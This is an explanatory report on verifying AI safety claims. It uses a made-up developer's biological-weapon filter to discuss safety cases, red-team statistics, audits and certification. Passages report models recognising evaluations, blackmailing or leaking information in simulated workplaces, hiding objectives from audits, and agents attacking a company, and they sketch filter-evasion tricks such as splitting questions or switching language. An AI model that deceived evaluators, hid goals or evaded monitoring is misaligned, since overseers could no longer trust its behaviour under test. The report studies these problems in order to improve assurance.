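# Certifying a Testing Process and Verifying That AI Safeguards Hold

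## Evidence of testing and evidence that safeguards hold

An AI safety claim is a statement that a named AI system keeps a stated risk below a stated level under stated conditions. Developers make such claims when they release a model, and regulators, customers and insurers act on them. Some of the evidence behind a claim is process evidence, which shows that an organisation has a procedure and followed it, for example that it ran a set of tests. A developer can have extensive process evidence even if a safeguard, meaning a specific protective measure such as a filter or an access limit, does not work. Effectiveness evidence shows that a safeguard does what its developer claims against a stated threat.

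The claims with the highest stakes concern frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines this as general-purpose AI that is at most a year behind the best current systems. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model from scratch or significantly extends the capabilities of an existing one, not one that only builds products on another company's model. The paper uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, such as testing a model's knowledge of virology. Verification is narrower and means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as the claim that the model tested is the same as the model on sale.

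Many frontier developers also publish a safety framework, a plan for assessing and limiting severe risks. It typically covers which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what protection it will add if a model has them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a summary of findings from the International AI Safety Report, counted twelve companies that had published frameworks in 2025 and described implementation as mixed. California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish one.

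### Four statements about one filter

Fernhill, an invented developer used as the example from here on, sells access to a general-purpose model. Its biologists think the model has learned enough microbiology that it could guide someone through making a biological weapon, so Fernhill has added a filter. The filter is a second, smaller model that checks every question and draft answer and blocks exchanges that appear to help with weapons. Fernhill's policy requires a test before release, in which the filter must block at least 98 percent of 1,000 harmful requests written by staff biologists. The filter blocks 990. Fernhill reports "99 percent" in its system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards, and releases the model.

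It is easy to run four statements together here:

1. Fernhill has a safety policy that requires a test of the filter.
2. Fernhill ran the test.
3. The filter stopped 990 of the 1,000 requests.
4. The filter now in use would defeat at least 99 in 100 would-be attackers who have a biology degree, an ordinary paid account and three months to spend.

Only the last of these is a safety claim. It specifies a system, a rate and a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and with what skill, time and access. Each of the others can be true even if the one after it is false.

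Writing a testing policy takes much less time than running the test. If a rival announces a launch and Fernhill brings its own date forward by three weeks, the policy could still be on the website even though nobody has run the test. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, a study of rules that make firms write their own safety plans, describe a law with the same gap. The Massachusetts Toxic Use Reduction Act requires firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the law does not require firms to carry the plans out. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. That is a good result for a law that does not require action, but about a fifth of facilities did not report carrying out any.

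Some AI safety frameworks leave it unclear which test they require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores these documents criterion by criterion, gave one developer half marks for evidence that its safeguards would be enough. The developer's framework listed only "potential" checks, which the developer might not run, and did not settle what evidence would suffice.

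Running the test does not guarantee that the published figure is right. Someone at Fernhill has to decide whether a response counts as blocked if it refuses the question and then gives half the answer. Engineers may have run the test set six times while they adjusted the filter, and reported the best run. Outsiders would have trouble telling because, as Brundage and colleagues note, public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of an evaluation or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Food inspectors have also had trouble observing the process they were meant to check. The US Food and Drug Administration could visit fish processors only once a year. Coglianese and Lazer report that in about half of those visits, the product line the inspector had picked was not running, so the inspector read the paperwork instead.

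The largest gap is between an honest report that a filter blocked 990 of 1,000 requests and a filter that holds. Fernhill's figure is a rate per request, and an attacker can ask more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This chance passes 50 percent at 69 attempts and reaches about 95 percent at 300, and three months is ample time for 300 attempts. The independence assumption is crude because a real attacker learns from each refusal, which raises the risk. The risk is also lower than these figures suggest, in that one leaked answer is far from enough to make a weapon. The calculation therefore can't be used to predict how a real filter will perform, but it shows that a 99 percent block rate is not the same as a 99 percent chance of stopping the attacker.

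Requests written by staff biologists may also differ from an attacker's. An attacker might split a question into harmless-looking pieces or put it in another language, and if the test left out such tricks, the 990 figure doesn't show how well the safeguards handle them. Safety plans at American meat plants had similar gaps. In the late 1990s the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) began to require plants to list the hazards at every stage of processing, choose the points at which to control them, set limits and keep records, a system known as HACCP. The department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001 and found significant violations in 44, including 42 with an incomplete hazard analysis. A plant can stay within every limit in its plan and still ship bad meat if the plan omits the hazard. The department had inspectors in every plant, but according to Coglianese and Lazer, they could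 judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good.

The system itself may also change after it is tested. Fernhill may retrain the filter in March because customers complained that it blocked vaccine research, while the card still shows January's figure. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Even if the system stays the same, test results may not carry over. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of the 2026 edition of the international report, notes that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in real use. One reason, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, is that some models can now tell an evaluation from ordinary use and can change their behaviour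 accordingly.

Safety can also improve while paperwork is faulty. In the same years that reviewers found those violations, USDA sampling showed *Salmonella* in meat and poultry down by roughly 10 to 60 percent from the levels before HACCP, depending on the product. Coglianese and Lazer warn that such before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. The figures are still a reason not to treat a faulty plan as proof of an unsafe product or dismiss process requirements as empty formalities.

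### Why outsiders cannot simply look

An outsider is anyone who must rely on a safety claim but doesn't work for the developer, such as a hospital that wants to buy Fernhill's model, an insurer that has to price the company's liability, a regulator, or a member of the public. Any of them could open an account and try to get past the filter. They would learn something about the public product, but nothing about a version that runs only inside the company or one with fewer restrictions that selected customers receive. Brundage and colleagues expect both kinds of version to matter more over time.

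Much of the secrecy is legitimate. A full description of the filter would help people trying to defeat it, and developers already withhold details of their threat models for biological and chemical weapons for this reason. Access alone would not be enough, because only a specialist can judge whether an answer about growing a pathogen gives real help or repeats a textbook, and an insurer is unlikely to employ one. Close examination is also expensive, and the expense rises with the confidence the outsider wants. Developers usually give assessors access under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom sees, and they can influence the timing and scope of the assessment and the publication of its findings.

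NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, argued that those who release AI systems should be responsible for proving that the systems perform as claimed. It suggested independent certification as one route, in which an outside body states that a system has met criteria fixed in advance. Such a certificate would cover the system itself, whereas certification to the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's procedures. A buyer who treats an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a verdict on Fernhill's filter is inferring the filter's strength from the company's policy alone. A safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, can mislead in a similar way. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) warns of "paper safety", in which a badly made safety case merely rubber-stamps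 the conclusion.

### Three ways to regulate

What outsiders see depends a good deal on what the law makes a developer produce. Coglianese and Lazer sort regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. The regulator can prescribe a technology at the acting stage, for example by requiring every frontier developer to run a filter of a certain design. It can set a performance level at the output stage, for example by requiring the filter to stop a given share of a given class of attack, by whatever means the developer likes. It can also require a management process at the planning stage, in which the developer must study how its model might do harm, write down what it will do about that, monitor the results, keep records and revise the plan. A technology rule would produce proof that Fernhill installed the filter, a performance rule would produce a measurement of what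 the filter does, and a management rule would produce mostly plans and logs.

Coglianese and Lazer say that requiring a performance level is usually the more cost-effective choice when government can measure the output cheaply, but often it cannot. Laboratory results on fresh meat may arrive after the meat has had to ship. No laboratory test exists for the safe handling of chemicals, and accidents are too rare to be a useful measure. Prescribing a technology works well only if firms have similar operations and fairly stable methods. Otherwise the rule will suit some firms badly and soon go out of date. The case for requiring a management process is strongest where outputs are hard to measure and firms differ, because there the firms know far more than the regulator about what could go wrong.

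Frontier AI seems to meet the measurement half of that condition easily. The output that matters in Fernhill's case is a biological attack, and a year without one is very little evidence that the filter works. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) adds that a general-purpose model has no single job to test. No one test can do for a model that writes code, drafts letters and explains immunology what the ordinary brake test does for an AI braking system in a car.

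The case for the other half of the condition, differences among firms, is weaker. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out that only a handful of developers can be at the frontier at once, whereas the American rules on chemical accidents covered tens of thousands of facilities. A regulator could get to know a handful of companies well. The condition still holds because Coglianese and Lazer also count change over time as a difference among firms, and models, products and methods of attack all change faster than an agency can rewrite a design standard.

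*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) starts from the same variety but concludes that regulators should govern applications instead of models. It argues that general-purpose systems share no purpose, so model-level rules end up broad in scope and shallow in substance. This argument is persuasive for hiring software but less so for Fernhill, because a person who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is not using an application in any supervised sector, and the developer is best placed to stop them.

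Even where the condition holds, a management rule works only if the firm has a reason to plan honestly. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm left alone will plan if the payoff it expects from acting on the plan exceeds the cost of planning, and will then act if the actual payoff is above zero. They think that most commonly a firm will do neither on its own, so the regulator must be able to detect and punish both failure to plan and failure to act on a plan. Punishing only failure to act can backfire. If a firm has a 10 percent chance of uncovering a $1 million saving by planning, its expected payoff is $100,000, and it will plan if planning costs less than that. If there is also a 10 percent chance that planning uncovers a hazard the regulator will make the firm fix for $2 million, the expected payoff drops to minus $100,000, and the firm would rather not plan. A developer whose own evaluations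 could force it to delay a release is in much the same position. Coglianese and Crum, who favour management rules for AI, accept that without continuing oversight firms may produce the required analyses as a formality, and conclude that some kind of auditing by regulators or third parties is necessary.

Measurement also gets easier when the regulator picks something narrower to measure. A tester can measure how often a skilled person gets past Fernhill's filter in a fixed time, even though nobody can measure Fernhill's effect on the frequency of biological attacks. Coglianese and Lazer allow their analysis to be applied to one component of a larger problem, and they describe how the USDA added limits for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its planning rules. Where a risk is well specified, Coglianese and Crum likewise accept specific requirements, such as a rule that a chatbot must respond with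 a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves. Help with a biological weapon is about as well specified as AI risks get, so a regulator could reasonably require Fernhill to maintain a management process across all its work and also to meet a performance level for this filter.

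## Stating a safety claim and choosing evidence that fits it

No test could contradict the sentence "our model is safe". If a customer gets help with a pathogen, Fernhill can reply that the customer used an old version, that the answer was in any textbook, or that nobody promised perfection. A claim that could turn out false has to name the system and its version, the threat model, the harm, the level below which the risk is supposed to stay, the conditions of use, and a date or event at which the claim expires. For its filter, Fernhill might write:

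> At most 1 in 1,000 attempts by an attacker gets a complete answer from version 4.2 of the model with version 7 of the filter. An attacker is a person with a biology degree, an ordinary paid account, three months and no help from inside Fernhill. An attempt is one conversation of up to 50 messages, in any language, that seeks instructions for one of twelve listed steps in making a biological weapon. An answer is complete if two of three outside biologists think a graduate could follow it without further help. The claim expires after six months, or as soon as Fernhill changes the model or the filter.

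Most of this wording settles questions that people would otherwise argue about after a failure. For instance, Fernhill's engineers can't decide afterward whether half an answer counts. The definition of an attempt also affects what the claim implies about attackers. If attempts are independent, an attacker who holds 300 conversations in three months has about a 26 percent chance of getting at least one complete answer, even if the claim is true. If Fernhill closes an account after ten blocked conversations and the attacker can't open another, the chance is about 1 percent. To conclude from this claim that the filter defeats 99 in 100 attackers, Fernhill must also show that its account closures work.

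Fernhill's existing result counts against the claim, because ten of the 1,000 requests got past the filter. If all ten produced complete answers and the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a test like this would produce ten or more failures only about once in nine million tries. Fernhill could ask biologists to grade the ten answers, since a request that gets past the filter may still get a useless reply. It could improve the filter and test it on new requests. It could also weaken the claim to "at most 1 in 50", which the result would support, at least for single requests like those the staff biologists wrote, because ten failures in 1,000 are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1.7 percent.

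Testing can't settle whether 1 in 1,000 is low enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), an early proposal to bring safety cases to this field, uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk, and people will disagree about what is acceptable. But if the claim states a level, an insurer who wants 1 in 100,000 can object to the number without disputing the measurement.

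### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers in older industries support a claim like this with a safety case. UK MAA's *MASSC Issue 3*, the British manual for military aircraft safety cases, builds them from claims, arguments and evidence. Fernhill's claim is the sentence about 1 in 1,000 attempts. Its evidence might be a test in which hired biologists attacked the filter 3,000 times. The argument explains why the test supports the claim: the biologists are as skilled as the attackers in the threat model and had enough time, the graders can recognise a complete answer, and customers get the same filter that was tested. Each of these is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence. The UK AI Security Institute has published a worked example of a safety case for safeguards against misuse.

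A list of completed tests lacks the argument connecting those tests to safety claims. Fernhill's list might show that the model passed a filter test, a security test and a bias test, but a reader could not tell which claim the security test supports, or notice that nobody tested the filter in Portuguese. Kelly (2011), a safety engineer at the University of York, supports safety cases for much the same reason. Without them, the role of a piece of evidence can be unclear, so developers need to state and justify the assumptions in their evidence.

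OpenAI has moved towards safety cases since July 2026, when its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 29 September it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines ask developers to do the following:

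- avoid rewarding a model for gaming a task, and check training data with both AI agents and human reviewers
- attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models train, using partly trained versions of the model
- monitor agents live, and pause a run automatically if an agent misbehaves
- store records of what agents did where nobody can edit them
- track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set blocking thresholds for this.

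The guidelines do not cover deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. That caution seems right, because most items on the list are actions. A developer could complete all of them without stating how likely an agent is to escape from its sandbox, which is the kind of claim a safety case has to support. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The reviewers it names are the company's Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, neither of which is an outsider in the sense used here.

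Safety cases also face a long-standing criticism that someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will look for reasons to think so. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, blamed the aircraft's recent safety case for missing the danger. In a passage reprinted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he wrote that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that 40 percent of the risks had not been properly resolved, including the one that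 destroyed the aircraft, and that the crews and engineers who worked on Nimrods had no part in the safety case. He said that military safety cases in general tended to be "self-fulfilling prophesies" and that audits of them looked at process rather than substance.

Haddon-Cave still wanted the armed forces to use safety cases. He called them "invaluable" in the same speech, and his inquiry had recommended keeping them in a shorter form, with a major role for front-line staff and a new name, "risk cases". According to UK MAA (2014), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but the new name was one of the four it rejected. The military manual now has a chapter on the Nimrod mistakes, and ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, covers them in an appendix to its own guide. But a warning in a manual is easy to ignore. Haddon-Cave takes a better answer to the criticism from Kelly, who wrote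 that a safety case needs someone with the skill to challenge its assumptions as well as someone to write it, and that the challenger is too often missing. At Fernhill, the challenger's job would be to find the attack that the safety case leaves out.

### How far evidence should move a belief

The challenger needs a way to tell strong evidence from weak. The test is to ask how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. This figure is the likelihood ratio, and it works on odds:

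odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Fernhill's safeguards are sound, and then learns that Fernhill has a management-system certificate, which certifies the company's procedures. If 95 percent of developers with sound safeguards and 80 percent of those with unsound ones would earn this certificate, then among 100 developers of each kind, 175 would hold it, 95 of them with sound safeguards. The hospital should now put the chance at 95 in 175, or about 54 percent. If Fernhill had instead passed a test that 90 percent of sound safeguards and 10 percent of unsound ones pass, the chance would be 90 percent.

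In this invented example, if all 200 developers applied, 5 sound and 20 unsound ones would fail to get the certificate, so the hospital should give a developer without one a 20 percent chance of being sound. The hospital would learn little from seeing that Fernhill had the certificate, but a lot from finding that it had applied and failed. This is a decent reason to keep asking for certificates, even ones that most applicants earn.

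The starting belief matters too. If only one safeguard in ten is sound, passing the same 90-to-10 test raises the chance that a safeguard is sound to just 50 percent. How the developer ran the test also matters. If Fernhill ran it six times and reported the best run, and each run gave an unsound filter an independent 10 percent chance of passing, an unsound filter would pass at least once 47 percent of the time. With the original starting belief, a reported pass would then support about 68 percent confidence that the filter is sound, instead of 90 percent.

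### What a clean test result establishes

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this ratio to red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system or its safeguards fail. The paper works out what a developer may conclude when the red team finds nothing. If an unsafe model produces harmful output in a share *u* of trials, and an acceptable model does so in a smaller share *s*, then after *n* independent trials with no harmful output, the ratio in favour of the acceptable model is ((1 − s) ÷ (1 − u))ⁿ.

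AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts. If the unsafe model fails once in 100 prompts and the acceptable one once in 200, a clean run on AdvBench has a likelihood ratio of about 14 and raises a 50 percent belief that the model is acceptable to 93 percent. If they fail once in 1,000 and once in 2,000, the ratio is only 1.3 and the belief rises to 56 percent, about the same as the hospital got from the certificate. When the harm is rarer, a clean result on the same number of prompts is weaker evidence, because even an unsafe model would probably pass.

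Kaur proves two theorems for a developer or regulator that has fixed the ratio it wants, the largest number of trials it can run, and how much safer the acceptable model is than the unsafe one. Together they show that some number of clean trials within that limit will reach the ratio if the harm rate is above a certain boundary, but none will if it is below. With a limit of 100,000 trials, a ratio of 2 and an acceptable model that fails half as often as the unsafe one, the boundary is about 1.4 harmful outputs per 100,000 trials. Kaur does not claim that help with weapons falls below this boundary, because nobody has good figures for how rare it is. The table shows how many clean, independent trials a developer needs, again assuming that the acceptable model fails half as often as the unsafe one.

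| What the clean result should do | Unsafe model fails 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds in favour of the acceptable model | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give the unsafe model less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Multiply the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Multiply the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

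If 2,995 independent attempts produce no complete answer, Fernhill can claim a success rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95 percent confidence. If one attempt succeeds, the company needs about 4,700 attempts in total to make the same claim. A regulator might want more evidence. Under Kaur's rule for choosing the ratio, a regulator who starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay should ask for a ratio of 100.

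The mathematics is correct, and Kaur says that it is elementary and that the underlying bound dates from 1983. But the abstract oversells it in two places. It describes the boundary as "calculable rather than merely a matter of judgment", but someone must first choose the two rates to compare. With a ratio of 100, telling 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 takes 9,204 clean trials, while telling 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000 takes 509. Whether the second comparison is good enough for Fernhill's filter is a matter of judgement, because it depends on how bad a filter that leaks 1 answer in 200 would be.

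The abstract also reports that for common harms a clean result outweighs a single reproduced failure. This is mostly because a single failure can also favor the acceptable model, as Kaur notes in the body of the paper. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, an unsafe model that fails once in 100 prompts should fail about five times, and an acceptable one that fails once in 200 should fail two or three times. One failure is therefore evidence for the acceptable model, and a clean result is stronger evidence for it. With 520 prompts, a clean result outweighs a failure that points to the unsafe model only if the unsafe model's rate is between about 1.3 and 2.7 per 1,000.

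The paper's most practical part is about skilled attackers. Suppose a red-team campaign breaks 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails to break Fernhill's model, that result is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe, the same ratio as for the 90-to-10 test above. If the unsafe model failed once in 1,000 prompts, a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide equally strong evidence. But if the campaign breaks 90 percent of both kinds of model, its failure to break Fernhill's isn't evidence either way.

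Developers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of red-team attempts that succeed. This rate doesn't distinguish the two campaigns. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such rates count as measurements of safety, and notes that Anthropic has called red teaming a "qualitative approach" that can be a precursor to quantitative tests. To weigh a clean result, an outsider needs to know how often the same red team succeeds against a model known to be unsafe. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the red team's success rate against them.

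Testers can easily overcount trials. An expert who asks a hundred questions, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. Even fixed prompts are rarely independent, because testers tend to write them from templates. If Fernhill's 3,000 attempts came from 120 templates with 25 variants each, and results within a template had a modest correlation of 0.1, the standard correction would divide 3,000 by 1 + 24 × 0.1, or 3.4. That leaves about 880 effective trials, too few for the claim. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate, but correlation always makes a clean result weaker evidence.

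Published reports often leave out the information readers need to make this correction. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an example in the paper, gives 4 harmful results on 328 prompts. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers can't calculate the share of harmful answers from the report.

Trials also have to resemble real use. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the harmful prompts resembled each other over three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This is weak evidence about Fernhill's problem, because the queries came from ordinary users, and no large public collection of real attacks exists. But a clean result still limits the failure rate only for inputs like those in the test. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying had the same weakness as evidence, because the fleet was ageing and the air force was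 using it more heavily than before. Fernhill's safety case needs an argument that its test attempts resemble real ones, and more trials of the same sort can't replace it.

### Claims that a property is absent

A single reproduced failure can show that a model is able to do something. If a red team's procedure gives a false alarm only 1 time in 100, one reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by about 100, raising a 50 percent probability to 99 percent. Clean results give much weaker support for the opposite claim, that no method of questioning could ever bring the ability out. Kaur estimates that they multiply the odds of that claim by only about 1, however many trials are run, because a model with the ability might show it very rarely.

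Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, make a related argument about hidden objectives (goals a model pursues without revealing them). They sort claims by whether behavioural evidence, gathered by watching what a model does, can support them. They rate it as sufficient for limits on bias, robustness to specified inputs and the presence of an ability, but not for showing that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. A model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that has none.

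A safety claim is called fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. Fernhill's claim about its filter is not fragile in the second sense, because it is about how often attackers get a complete answer, which testers can count. The harm is catastrophic, which affects how strong the evidence should be, but the claim can still be tested.

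Their argument is sound for a model that hides perfectly. A clean test is then equally likely with or without the hidden objective, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result should not change anyone's belief. But "cannot verify" is too strong for a model that hides imperfectly. If models with a hidden objective give themselves away in 30 percent of audits and other models never raise a false alarm, a clean audit has a ratio of 1.4 and raises a 50 percent belief that the model has no hidden objective to 59 percent. That is weak evidence, but it's better than the certificate. Repeating the audit may not add much, because a model that recognised the first audit will probably recognise the second. Kaur similarly argues that if one strategy governs all of a model's behaviour under test, that strategy limits what any number of tests can reveal.

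Much therefore depends on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments by Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or leaked information in simulated workplaces, and models distinguished tests from real use. Awareness can also distort the comparison with a known unsafe model. If that model doesn't realise it is being tested and Fernhill's model does, the red team's success rate against the known model will overstate the team's chance of catching Fernhill's.

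However, a failure that appears only after testing doesn't prove that the model was hiding it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff who used a model on long tasks saw kinds of failure that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI attributes these failures to persistence, since a model that works for longer has more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

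Seth and Sankarapu also try to show how widely governments rely on the wrong kind of evidence. They coded 21 laws, standards and voluntary commitments on a scale of access that runs from querying a model, to reading documents about it, to partial and then full access to its internals, to inspection by the state. For each instrument, they compared the access its accepted evidence requires with the access outside evaluators normally get, and called the shortfall the audit gap. They coded sixteen instruments amber, meaning special access arrangements could close the gap, and three red, meaning evaluators do not have the necessary access at scale. Singapore's testing toolkit, AI Verify, falls between green and amber, and a United Nations resolution has no colour.

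This coding rests on Seth and Sankarapu's judgement, and some of it does not follow from their own definitions. California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act have the same access code, for querying plus documents, yet SB 53 is red and Article 55 is amber. SB 53 is red because they read the law as assuming that developers can show the absence of hidden objectives. That reading may be fair, but the definition is about the access required to obtain the accepted evidence, not what developers claim. Outside evaluators can already query models and read documents, so by that definition SB 53 would have little or no gap.

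The text also gives four red rows where the table has three, apparently because it counts one vetoed California bill twice. The authors checked only four of the 21 rows against the original legal texts. They describe the coding as partly normative and concede that some of these rules may require an accountable process by design, because full verification is out of reach. The argument about hidden objectives doesn't depend on the coding, but the table is weak support for the claim that no major regime matches its demands to what evaluators can check.

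Their proposed remedy is evidence from inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and predicts whether some concept is present. In activation patching, a researcher replaces the activations at one point with those from a different input and checks whether the output changes, which helps to show what that part of the model does. In the best result they cite, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used probes to catch 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Such a probe would be roughly 20 to 100 times as likely to raise no alarm on an honest response as on a deceptive one. This ratio is very good, but it applies to single responses in the scenarios the researchers tested, and a model with a hidden objective could answer honestly for months.

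Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are immature. Models pack more concepts into their activations than the activations have dimensions, so a probe may detect something other than what its name suggests. Sparse autoencoders, another popular technique, have done worse than simple probes in several studies. A developer could also train a model to give reassuring readings. They therefore suggest a voluntary trial that combines three kinds of evidence: a probe, activation patching, and a comparison of the model before and after its safety training. An outside verifier would reproduce each result on secure hardware, compare it with thresholds fixed in advance, and publish the outcome even if it was a failure. They think that probes and small-scale patching are feasible today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but that full patching is not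 feasible for models with 405 billion or more.

The trial would be worth running, but it would not test the hardest part of their argument. It covers only claims that "the model reliably does this in that context", such as refusing to help with a biological weapon, and testers can already measure refusals from outside. A trial of absence claims would use models in which researchers had planted a hidden objective, and would measure how often verifiers found it with and without access to the model's internals. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise of this kind, and the teams with interpretability tools did better than a team without access to the data. As Seth and Sankarapu describe it, the teams differed in both tools and access, so the result doesn't show which of the two helped. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident in training.

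A developer that can't show that a model has no hidden objective can sometimes claim instead that the model could do little harm even if it had one. Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) sketched a safety case for this approach, called AI control, which restricts what the model can do. OpenAI reasons similarly about training. Because it can't yet fully rely on a model's good behaviour, it says that frontier training should have no live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. Testers can attack and perhaps refute a claim that a model cannot get out.

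Seth and Sankarapu reply that control limits risk only while the restrictions hold. This matters for Fernhill because its customers may connect the model to their own email and files, where Fernhill cannot enforce restrictions. For those uses, Fernhill could accurately report that its audits found no hidden objective, and state how often the same audits find a deliberately planted one, but it could not claim that the model has none.

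## What process certificates examine and how they have performed

The hospital's estimate rose from 50 to 54 percent when it learned of Fernhill's certificate, but the pass rates behind that change were invented. How much a real certificate should change a buyer's estimate depends on what the auditors examine and on what has happened at certified firms in industries that have used such certificates for decades.

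The main standard for AI companies is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. According to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, it requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. Private firms called certification bodies, not ISO, carry out the audits and issue the certificates.

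### How a company gets the certificate

Certification bodies follow the same general rulebook, ISO/IEC 17021-1, whether they audit a bakery's quality control or an AI developer. A 2025 supplement, summarised in iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. Accreditation, in which a national body checks a certifier's competence, is optional according to *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, the association of accreditation bodies. CEPA reports that Britain's national accreditation service approved the British Standards Institution in January 2026 as the first certifier under its scheme for AI certificates.

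Fernhill would begin by proposing a scope. The *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017* (2021), a Philippine government form for vetting certifiers, restates the rulebook clause by clause and lists the desired scope as the first thing a certifier should ask an applicant about. Fernhill could propose its whole business or only the chatbot it sells to hospitals. The certifier has to make sure the scope printed on the certificate is not misleading, but Fernhill doesn't have to include every model it owns.

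Fernhill also helps decide which controls apply to it. An annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38, and a company that leaves one out must justify the omission in a document called a statement of applicability. One control requires the company to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems, and by what criteria. Fernhill would cite its filter test and 98 percent pass mark. The standard sets no pass mark, so if Fernhill had chosen 90 percent instead, an auditor could question the risk assessment behind that choice but could not cite a clause that requires 98.

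The audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read Fernhill's policies, talk to staff and check that the company is planning and carrying out internal audits. They warn Fernhill of anything they might later write up as a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. In stage 2 they visit the company to see whether people do what the documents describe. They agree on the dates with Fernhill in advance, and Fernhill can object to a particular auditor for a valid reason.

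SON (2026), Nigeria's standards body, divides the visit into document review, staff interviews and inspections. Auditors work from samples, which limits what they find. Suppose Fernhill changed its filter 60 times last year and skipped the required test six of those times. An auditor who pulls ten records at random has about a 68 percent chance of finding at least one skipped test. If Fernhill skipped the test only once, the chance is 17 percent.

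When the auditors find a nonconformity, Fernhill has to propose a correction. TÜV NORD CERT, a German certifier, issues a certificate only after it has accepted the corrections. Under the rulebook, the certifier must verify that the company has fixed a major nonconformity, but it can accept a plan for fixing a minor one. A missing test record might therefore still be missing when Fernhill receives its certificate.

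The certificate usually lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. Between audits, Fernhill must tell the certifier about matters that may affect the management system. The rulebook's examples are changes of ownership, key staff, sites or scope, and major changes to the management system, but they do not include a new model. Fernhill could retrain its model and replace the filter between visits without triggering a review, as long as it followed the same procedure each time.

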